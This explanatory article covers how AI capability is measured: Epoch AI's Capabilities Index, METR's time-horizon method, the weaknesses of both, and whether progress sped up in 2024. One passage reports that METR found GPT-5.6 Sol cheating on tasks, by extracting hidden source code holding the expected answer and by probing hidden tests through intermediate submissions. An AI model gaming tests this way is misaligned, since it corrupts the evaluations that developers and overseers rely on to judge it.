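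The rule means that the ECI needs a steady supply of hard tests. If most available benchmarks saturated, a new frontier model might not have four useful results, and Epoch AI could not score it until someone tested it on harder ones. Old models must also take the new tests, since a test that only the newest models have taken does little to connect them to the old ones. Otherwise, the method takes little work. As Epoch AI points out, it mostly combines existing results, so nobody has to vote on answers or run new tests.

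Using one score per benchmark instead of the answers to each question makes the results depend on how the questions are grouped. MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, enters the fit as one number. If its makers split those questions into two benchmarks, MMLU would count roughly twice, and the estimated capabilities would shift even though no model had answered anything differently. School examiners avoid this by fitting individual questions. The "Rosetta Stone" researchers would have preferred to do the same, but for many benchmarks only the totals are public.

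Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, scaled to match the general one. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. It is therefore relatively strong at mathematics, which the general score alone would hide.

### The scores in September 2026

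Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 predates GPT-6 Astra. It also predates the Bayesian method, so its margins come from resampling and show the range that contains 90% of the samples.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
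| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | none |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 |

The top four models are within 1.4 points of each other, about the size of an ordinary revision, so their order means little. The 12.5-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 is much more reliable, since even the bottom of Claude Fable 5's range is more than 9 points above GPT-5.

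GPT-5.1 has the narrowest range of those shown, at 2.3 points, partly because it is close to an anchor. The range widens to 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and to nearly 18 for LLaMA-7B. Comparisons across long periods are therefore less precise than recent ones, at least in points, but the gap between LLaMA-7B and the 2026 models is so large that the lower precision hardly matters.

### Four abilities instead of one

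If each model has a single capability score, a more capable model should do better on every test. Real models don't strictly follow this pattern. In the "Rosetta Stone" data, Claude models beat their predicted scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and fell short on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. An earlier analysis by Greg Burnham at Epoch AI found that a second factor explained part of the scores. He called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

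The assumption that one number can capture ability fails much more badly when the scale includes people. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added human results to the framework. Science and engineering graduates score about 98% on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Highly skilled people working outside their own field score about 22% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing. Many AI models do well on GPQA and badly on the puzzles. No single number can place such a model above or below those people, because the model does better on GPQA and the people do better on the puzzles.

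The lab's researchers then built a version with four abilities in the summer of 2026. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The curve for a multiple-choice test starts at the score that guessing would earn. Besides AI models, the researchers included nine groups of people, among them average people, experts in a field, committees of experts and two groups of high-school students.

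They named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

- On fluid intelligence, which covers abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, the best models were above average people and below experts.
- On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models had passed every human group. The researchers put this down more to breadth of recall than to skill at doing science.
- On agentic capabilities, meaning long tasks such as software projects, the best models were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist at the end of August 2026.
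- On older question-answering tests, people came out ahead, but nobody had run the current frontier models on the tests that define this ability. The result therefore reflects missing data.

The four-ability version predicted held-out scores far better than the single-ability version, which is good evidence that a single number leaves out real information about ability. The single-ability version still ranks models sensibly when people aren't included.

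The positions of the human groups are much less certain. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, about six per test-taker, and without extra assumptions repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and committees to be at least as good as their members. They also nudged the estimates toward each new release in a model family being better than the last. Their version is therefore less suitable than the ECI for checking whether new models are better, since it partly assumes that they are.

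Even with those assumptions, four of the ten runs put the human groups markedly lower on agentic capabilities. If the trend continued, the best models would pass a committee of experts by mid-2027 in the other six runs, and would pass every human group sooner in these four. The human scores for agentic work come from only a handful of measurements, so more human results on long tasks would reduce this uncertainty.

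## Does measuring tasks in human working time avoid the problem?

METR measures a task's difficulty by hiring skilled professionals to do it and timing them, whereas item response theory estimates how hard a benchmark is from the scores of the models that take it. METR treats the time people need as the task's length. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

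### How METR calculates a time horizon

Version 1.1 of METR's test has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. To time the tasks, METR hires people who get roughly the same instructions and tools as the models and work as fast as they can. They have about five years of experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours.

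Each model then tries every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR assumes that the chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

chance of success = σ(slope × (log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. This is almost the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. METR's software finds the *h* and the slope that make the model's record of passes and failures most probable.

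The same formula says that the odds of success are (*h* / *t*) raised to the power of the slope. Here are two imaginary models with a 50% horizon of 2 hours:

| Task length | Chance of success, slope 1 | Chance of success, slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 32 hours | 6% | 20% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%, which is 30 minutes for the first model and 7.5 minutes for the second. Real curves are fairly shallow. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

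A 2-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model with that horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every 2-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why hours look like a natural unit

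Time has a true zero and equal units, and using it doesn't require fixing a particular model's score at 130. Most people also know roughly what an hour's work is.

Human time can also link tests that no single model could usefully take. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that GPT-2 could barely write a coherent paragraph, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write complex programs in one go. METR put both on one chart by combining three sets of tasks and ordering them all by how long people took. If the times are right, METR can add harder tasks later without running old models on them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, needs some models that have taken both the old and new tests.

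The number of tasks at each length also affects a model's time horizon much less than its raw score. If METR doubled the number of 1-hour tasks, a model that solves most of them would get a higher raw score, but its horizon would stay roughly the same, because the horizon depends on where its success rate drops. This removes much of the distortion from a benchmark's mix of easy and hard tasks, but only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, and to the same degree all along the scale.

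### Whose hours?

Different people need different amounts of time for the same task. On tasks taken from maintaining METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times faster than the people it hired, according to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. METR says its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it times don't know the project. It suggests treating a 2-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

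In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of its peers. This is a serious problem for the absolute figures but a smaller one for the trend. If everyone METR timed had been twice as fast, every task would count as half as long, and horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours would become 30 minutes, 1 hour and 2 hours, but the horizon would still double at the same rate.

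A reanalysis of METR's data suggests that errors in human working times affect estimated time horizons much more than they affect the growth trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that an error in working times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

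An error that grows with task length would be worse, because it would distort the trend. For example, if METR's strongest people tended to do the hardest tasks, the long tasks would look too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, but METR (2026) successfully timed people on only five of them. Researchers estimated the length of the rest. METR compared estimates with measured times where it had both, and concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore take 4 hours or 64.

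These errors probably inflate the top of the scale. Suppose ten tasks all take 8 hours, but the estimates range from 4 to 16. A model that solves a task listed at 16 hours then gets credit for a task twice as long as the one it did. One rough correction for this noise would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a cut of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

### How the scale moved in 2026

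METR replaced its original test with version 1.1 in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. It then re-estimated horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The table shows some of the results in minutes.

| Model | Original test | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
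| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

If human time fully determined how hard a task is for a model, changing the tasks would move models' time horizons only by chance. On version 1.1, the oldest models' horizons went down and the newer ones' went up, so the trend got steeper, although most of the new values lie within the old margins of error, which are wide. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times GPT-4's on the original test and 61 times on version 1.1. Over the 29 months between the two models' releases, that is a doubling every 6.2 months on the original test and every 4.9 months on version 1.1.

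METR's own estimate of the doubling time, fitted to all its models since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks this is probably because the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old values in both calculations.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software, which had penalized steep slopes and so made every model's curve slightly too flat. If a model succeeds on 80% of 1-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 4 hours with a slope of 1 but 5.7 hours with a slope of 0.8, because the flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 has changed from 289 to 320 to 293 minutes.

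METR (2026) also tried other reasonable ways of fitting the curve, most of which lowered the latest horizons further. These alternatives cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the top model on the chart at the time, by up to about a third. In one test, METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. This happened because a few failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

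A handful of tasks can matter just as much. Excluding METR's public tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, five machine-learning tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the result is just noise from a small test.

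### Running out of long tasks

METR finds a model's horizon by comparing tasks it can do with longer ones it can't. No task in version 1.1 is longer than 30 hours, so if a model solves most of the longest ones, METR has little evidence about the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged test as nearly saturated.

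A scale based on human working time has no maximum in principle, but the available tasks limit what it can measure in practice. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model's true horizon could be 20 hours or 200, and a stronger model might get the same label.

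Near that ceiling, the result can depend on a scoring decision. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

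| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. None of the three treatments is clearly right, because when a model cheats, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure may be too harsh, counting it as a success is too generous, and discarding it left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the other leading models.

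METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original test, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Longer tasks let the test measure more capable models, but they are the hardest to time people on, and adding work that requires judgement changes what the hours measure.

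### Hours or doublings?

If the best model can do 1-hour tasks one year, 2-hour tasks the next and 4-hour tasks the year after, the second gain is twice the first in hours but equal to it in doublings. Charts of time horizons usually use a logarithmic axis, which gives each doubling the same space, but people often describe the trend as exponential growth in capability, which treats each additional hour as an equal gain.

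*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the exponential curve in METR's time horizons partly restates a roughly linear rise in the share of METR's tasks that the best models solve. That share has risen more steeply since 2024, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 points of raw score. *How to game the METR plot* similarly suggests that the horizon may add little information beyond the accuracy measure the post compares it with.

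The 6 points follow from how METR's tasks are spread across lengths. There are about 17 doublings between 1 second and 30 hours. If the tasks were spread evenly over them, each doubling would contain about 6% of the tasks, and a model whose horizon doubled would solve about 6% more of the tasks. The real spread is close to this. For example, the 66 shortest tasks range from 1 to 30 seconds, which is about five doublings, and make up 29% of the test.

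METR didn't invent the exponential, since people do need anything from a second to several days for these tasks, and better models do solve the longer ones. But one explanation for it, given in the essay, has little to do with AI. Research on human response times often finds that the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. Suppose problems at difficulty levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 take people 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. A model that improves by one level a year would have an exponentially growing horizon, even though it was improving steadily.

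Treating hours as equal units of capability also has odd consequences. The next table uses METR's figures for four models. (The first two come from before the March fix, which changed older models less.)

| Step | 50% horizon, in minutes | Minutes gained | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.5 to 60 | 56.5 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 to 293 | 233 | 2.3 |
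| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 293 to 719 | 426 | 1.3 |

Measured in minutes, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 (426 minutes) is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes). Hardly anyone who used both models would agree. Measured in doublings, the step is about a fifth of the progress since GPT-4. The essay acknowledges that the comparison is unkind, because Claude Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its margin of error was huge. On the 80% horizon, the step in minutes is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But any quantity that keeps doubling will soon give a similar result, because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

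Doublings therefore seem the better unit, but they may not be equal either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Like other benchmark scales, the logarithmic scale is stretched in some places and squeezed in others, and it may also be uneven where METR's short tasks meet its long ones.

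### METR's cautions and the case for keeping hours

METR warns against most of the popular readings of its chart. In a January 2026 note (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors wrote that they had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A horizon also applies only to the kind of work tested. It was similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models had poor vision.

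A model with an 8-hour horizon also does not replace a worker for a day. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real jobs depend on earlier conversations and other people. Some work is worth handing to a model only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR would need about 300 varied tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on real research work are far shorter than METR's chart implies. He writes that the 80% horizon on such work at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart had predicted.

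The note still defends the measure for its original purpose, estimating the rate of progress over many years. METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 100,000, or about 17 doublings. If METR had listed its longest tasks at twice their true length and got the shortest ones right, correcting the error would remove one of those 17 doublings and change the estimated doubling time by only about 6%. An error of that size would matter more on most other benchmarks, because few cover such a wide range of difficulty.

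People also sell their work by the hour, so working time has a practical meaning that an Elo rating or an index score lacks. A model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much to an employer, but the evidence so far is discouraging. While the best models' time horizon rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of software engineers using AI found effects ranging from a 20% loss of productivity to a 20% gain, with many caveats.

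The argument from the wide range of task lengths doesn't work over short periods. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is only 1.3 doublings longer than Claude Opus 4.5's, so if the estimate for Opus 4.6 were too high by a factor of two, most of the gap would disappear.

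## Did AI progress speed up in 2024, or did the scales change?

AI has improved faster since 2024 on both METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the ECI acceleration at 90%, and compares it with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

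The best score rose from about 130 in June 2024 to 162.5 two years later. At the earlier pace of 8 points a year, it would have reached only 146, about what the best models scored in spring 2025. If the scale is sound, AI is more than a year ahead of where the earlier pace would have put it.

The ECI's two anchors can't have caused the acceleration, because they stretch the whole scale by the same factor. The scale could still have caused it if a one-point increase near the top represents a smaller gain in ability than a one-point increase lower down.

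Epoch AI links the faster pace to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model during training for good results. The dates don't quite match, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the break in the ECI. But the break's date is imprecise because it is estimated from a few record-setting models, and the researchers acknowledge that they looked for a single break in their original paper, when a real acceleration might be more gradual. Epoch AI has since split the data by type of model instead, and found that the frontier rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.

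### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for the speed-up in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fits eight curves to each measure, from the slowest, a single straight line through all the data, to the fastest, a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date.

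A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so the researchers judged the curves by their predictions. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured how far its predictions were from the scores over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test. Suppose the best scores, taken every six months, were 126, 130 and 134. A straight line predicts 138 next. If the real score is 141.5, the line is off by 3.5 points, and a curve that bends upwards may do better.

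Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the researchers could not say exactly how fast progress had become, or whether it was still speeding up. The results held up when they prepared the data differently, including when they filled in daily values between record-setting models so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

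On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions, which means no acceleration. WeirdML is the only one of the four measures that uses a single fixed test. The tests in the ECI change over the years, and both the mathematics index and METR's test join easier sets of problems to harder ones. If the speed-up came from changes in the tests, a fixed test would not show it.

Another explanation, from Epoch AI, is that WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. This is plausible, but the explanation has to depend on those restrictions rather than the subject, because a computer can check WeirdML answers just as it checks the maths and coding answers on which progress did speed up. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the researchers might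 have missed a real change. The result is a reason to suspect the scales, but it doesn't show that they are at fault.

Even if the acceleration is real, it may not be general. The three measures that show it rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can train models on answers that a computer marks. Progress may have been slower on work that is harder to mark. For example, Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 update, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

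### The sizes of the gaps come from the assumed curve

Gregory Lewis, in the 2026 forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the shared acceleration may be an artefact of how researchers build the scales. He starts from the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses to convert benchmark scores into points. On this curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a test counts as the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Each test can have its own difficulty and steepness, but the ECI assumes that every test's curve has the same basic shape.

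If the curves' shape can vary from test to test, the data determine only the order of the models. Shrinking every ECI point above the April 2024 frontier to 8/15 of its size would preserve every model's rank, but the frontier would then rise by 8 points a year throughout, with no acceleration. Only the assumption about the curves' shape rules out this rescaling.

A small error in that shape could make progress appear to accelerate. For example, models A and B take an old test, E takes a new one, and C and D take both. B came out a year after A, and E a year after D.

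| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | |
| B | 50% | |
| C | 95% | 20% |
| D | 97% | 40% |
| E | | 80% |

On the old test, B is 0.85 log-odds units above A. D is 0.53 units above C on the old test and 0.98 above C on the new one, so the new test must be 1.84 times as steep. E is 1.79 units above D on the new test, or 0.97 units on the old scale. Progress was therefore almost steady, at 0.85 units in the early year and 0.97 in the later one.

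Suppose 2% of the old test's questions have wrong answers in the key, so its real ceiling is 98%. The gap between C and D on that test grows from 0.53 to 1.12 units, because both models are closer to a perfect score than they seemed. That makes the new test less steep than the old one, and the gain from D to E comes to 2.05 units. The gain from A to B hardly changes, at 0.86. Lowering the ceiling by two percentage points is therefore enough to make the same scores show progress more than doubling.

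Epoch AI corrects for the floors and ceilings it knows about, and the ECI links old and new tests through many models, so the index is unlikely to contain a single error as damaging as this one. But a scale that joins many tests end to end has several such links, and their errors may not cancel out. School examiners face the same problem when they join tests for different ages into one scale. Depending on the method, the measured gaps between pupils widen or narrow with age, and little evidence could show which method is right.

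### GPT-3 to GPT-4 to GPT-5

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found GPT-5 the less impressive advance. The paper suggests that GPT-5 was less of a surprise because people had already seen many strong models since GPT-4. It also suggests that the estimates for the oldest models might be especially unreliable because few benchmark results exist for them.

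Lewis's simpler explanation is that the gaps reflect the method's assumptions and need not match anyone's impression of progress. Measured in hours, METR's time horizons would make the second step about 30 times as large as the first. Nobody has a measure of ability that could show whether the right ratio is 30, 2 or one half.

The explanation about sparse data is reasonable, but it also weakens the claim that progress accelerated. Epoch AI extended the ECI back to December 2021 to estimate the old pace, and it advises caution about scores from before 2023. The figure of 8 points a year therefore depends partly on the scale's least reliable scores.

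Starting with GPT-4 avoids those scores, but the result still depends on which edition of the index one uses. Epoch AI's September 2026 table listed GPT-4 at 126.2. By November, GPT-4's score was 122, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI had adopted its Bayesian method by then, which may explain the change.

| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 122 |
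| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 130 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150 | 150 |
| Points a year, GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Points a year, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| Later pace ÷ earlier pace | 5.9 | 2.8 |

Revising one old model's score by 4 points halves the apparent acceleration. Two models per period are far too few for a reliable estimate, and GPT-4's score was always uncertain by several points. But progress is faster in the later period in both columns, as it is in Epoch AI's own analysis, so the speedup itself is much better established than its size.

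### Tests built to separate current models

Benchmark makers want tests that distinguish today's best models, so those models' abilities influence which tests they write. If models improve mainly at reasoning, benchmark makers write reasoning tests, and scores on those tests feed into the next edition of the index.

Lewis looked for signs of this in the data behind the ECI. Tests released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. When he removed the regularisation penalty that Epoch AI then used, the ratio rose to about 2. Many of the new tests covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest.

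The ECI estimates each test's steepness and allows for it, so a steeper test doesn't inflate progress by itself. But if the estimated slope is too low, the formula infers a larger gain in ability from the same rise in score. If newer tests are twice as steep as older ones but the index treats them as 1.5 times as steep, it overstates gains measured on newer tests by about a third. Correcting for that would reduce 15 points a year to about 11, which is still 40% faster than 8. This is a rough bound on one source of error, and Lewis himself doubts that the penalty was strong enough to matter much.

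He puts more weight on the change in subject. An index that mixes several skills will rise faster if its makers add tests of the skill that is improving fastest. Suppose models steadily gain 15 points a year on reasoning tests and 1 point a year on everything else. If reasoning tests go from half the index's weight to all of it, the index goes from rising 8 points a year to rising 15, even though the models are improving no faster on either kind of test.

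But the mix of tests can explain the whole acceleration only if models were already gaining about 15 points a year on reasoning before 2024, because no change of weights can make a weighted average rise faster than its fastest-growing part. This is only a guide, since the ECI isn't exactly a weighted average and a change of tests can also lift the newest models in one jump. If reasoning was improving more slowly than 15 points a year before 2024, as the arrival of reasoning models would suggest, then part of the acceleration is real.

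### The join in METR's tasks

People often treat METR's time horizons as independent support for the ECI. *METR Time Horizons* uses the ECI as a "sanity check" on its estimate that horizons had begun to double twice as fast, and finds a similar change in early 2024. Lewis thinks the two measures may have the same flaw.

METR's shortest tasks, roughly the easiest quarter, come from a collection of single programming steps, while most of the rest come from a collection of longer projects. A longer project resembles a chain of single steps that must all succeed. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step project rises from 35% to 60%, so the same improvement produces a much larger gain on longer projects. Frontier models' raw score on METR's test began to rise faster at about 25%, the point where the short tasks end and the longer projects begin.

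The same join would explain why Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell when METR counted the model's failures on short tasks as passes, since the fitted curve could then follow the longer projects more closely. METR also found a faster trend in its original paper when it used only the longer projects.

Unevenness elsewhere on METR's scale is a less convincing explanation. Fithian's reanalysis found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, so if models improved steadily, their horizons would grow quickly through that range and then more slowly. But growth sped up after models had passed that range. The best horizon rose from 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to 60 minutes in February 2025, doubling about every 6 months, and then to 293 minutes by November 2025, doubling about every 4 months.

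METR could test the effect of joining the two kinds of task by giving each model one slope for the short tasks and another for the long projects. If the 2024 acceleration then disappeared from METR's results, the acceleration in the ECI would lose its main supporting evidence.

### How strong is the objection?

Lewis calls his case "far from conclusive". A tilt in the tests would make newer tests look steeper, but they may actually be steeper, with the ECI correctly allowing for it. Or the old tests may look flat because most of the models that took them scored near the top, where the data give little information about the slope. He also had to look up some of the tests' release dates himself, and he chose 2024 as the dividing line arbitrarily.

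His figures of 1.5 and 2 come from the earlier version of the ECI, which penalized large values. Epoch AI has since replaced that method, and nobody seems to have repeated his comparison with the new one.

His objection doesn't affect the order of the models, as he acknowledges. Replacing each model's ECI with its rank gives almost the same result, with a correlation of about 0.97. But ranks can't measure speed. If a company released a hundred tiny upgrades in place of one large one, the best model would climb a hundred ranks instead of one, even though AI ended up no better. The order is therefore fairly good evidence that one model is better than another, but it isn't enough to show how fast the best models are improving.

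WeirdML and the mathematics index fit his account loosely. WeirdML is a single test with a gentle slope, and it shows no acceleration. The mathematics index has only one test from before 2024, which is 30% to 40% less steep than the later ones, and he thought the index's bend looked smaller than the ECI's. He admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

Models probably did start to improve faster at mathematics and programming in 2024, but the 90% figure is much less certain than it looks. The scale could account for the whole change only if reasoning skills had already been improving at the later pace before 2024, or if the assumed curves were badly wrong. Both are possible, but Epoch AI's explanation requires fewer assumptions, because developers adopted a new way of training models at about the time the scores began to rise faster.

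### Experiments that would settle more of it

Running old models on new tests would help most to answer this question. GPT-4-era models have few results on tests released after 2024, and more results would show directly how fast reasoning was improving before anyone built tests for it. If the old models were gaining about 15 points a year on reasoning tests, the mix of tests explains the acceleration. If they were gaining far less, the acceleration is at least partly real. Companies withdraw their older models, but anyone can still run the open ones, such as Meta's Llama 2.

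Researchers could refit the index on a fixed set of tests that covers both periods, so that changes in the tests could not affect the trend. Lewis did not try refitting on subsets. The data are already sparse, and if an acceleration disappeared after he discarded half of them, the result would mean little. Filling in the missing scores first would solve that problem. The best tests have a wide range of difficulty, because a narrow range puts the old models at the bottom of the scale or the new ones at the top.

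Another check is to fit curves of other shapes and publish the acceleration under each. The S-curve and a straight line fit the existing scores about equally well. Chess federations once replaced the bell-shaped curve behind their ratings with a logistic curve because it better predicted how often weak players beat strong ones. AI researchers could choose between curves in the same way if they had enough results near the top and bottom of each test, where the curves differ most and today's scores are noisiest.

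Simulations are less useful here. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that its method reliably detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months on artificial data. This suggests the method can handle random noise. But if the artificial scores follow the same formula as the index, they can't show what happens when real tests depart from it.

### Anthropic's own index

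Anthropic relies on a similar scale to judge whether AI is speeding up its research. It adapted Epoch AI's published code into an internal version, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them Anthropic's own. Few models have taken both the internal and the public tests, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores. Anthropic began publishing AECI results in the system card (a developer's report on a model's test results and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. It published them only as a plot, so abstatisticalconsulting had to read the values off the image for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

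Anthropic fits a line to its best models' scores over time and compares the recent slope with the earlier one. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that the line fitted to models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend, while Opus 4.7 was 1 point above it.

Those two models show how hard it is to tell a faster pace from a single jump. If the frontier jumped once by 5.8 points and otherwise kept its old pace, it would rise by 19.4 points that year, or 1.4 times the usual amount. The ratio would then fall back to 1. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that Anthropic's public models alone could support the single-jump reading ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI).

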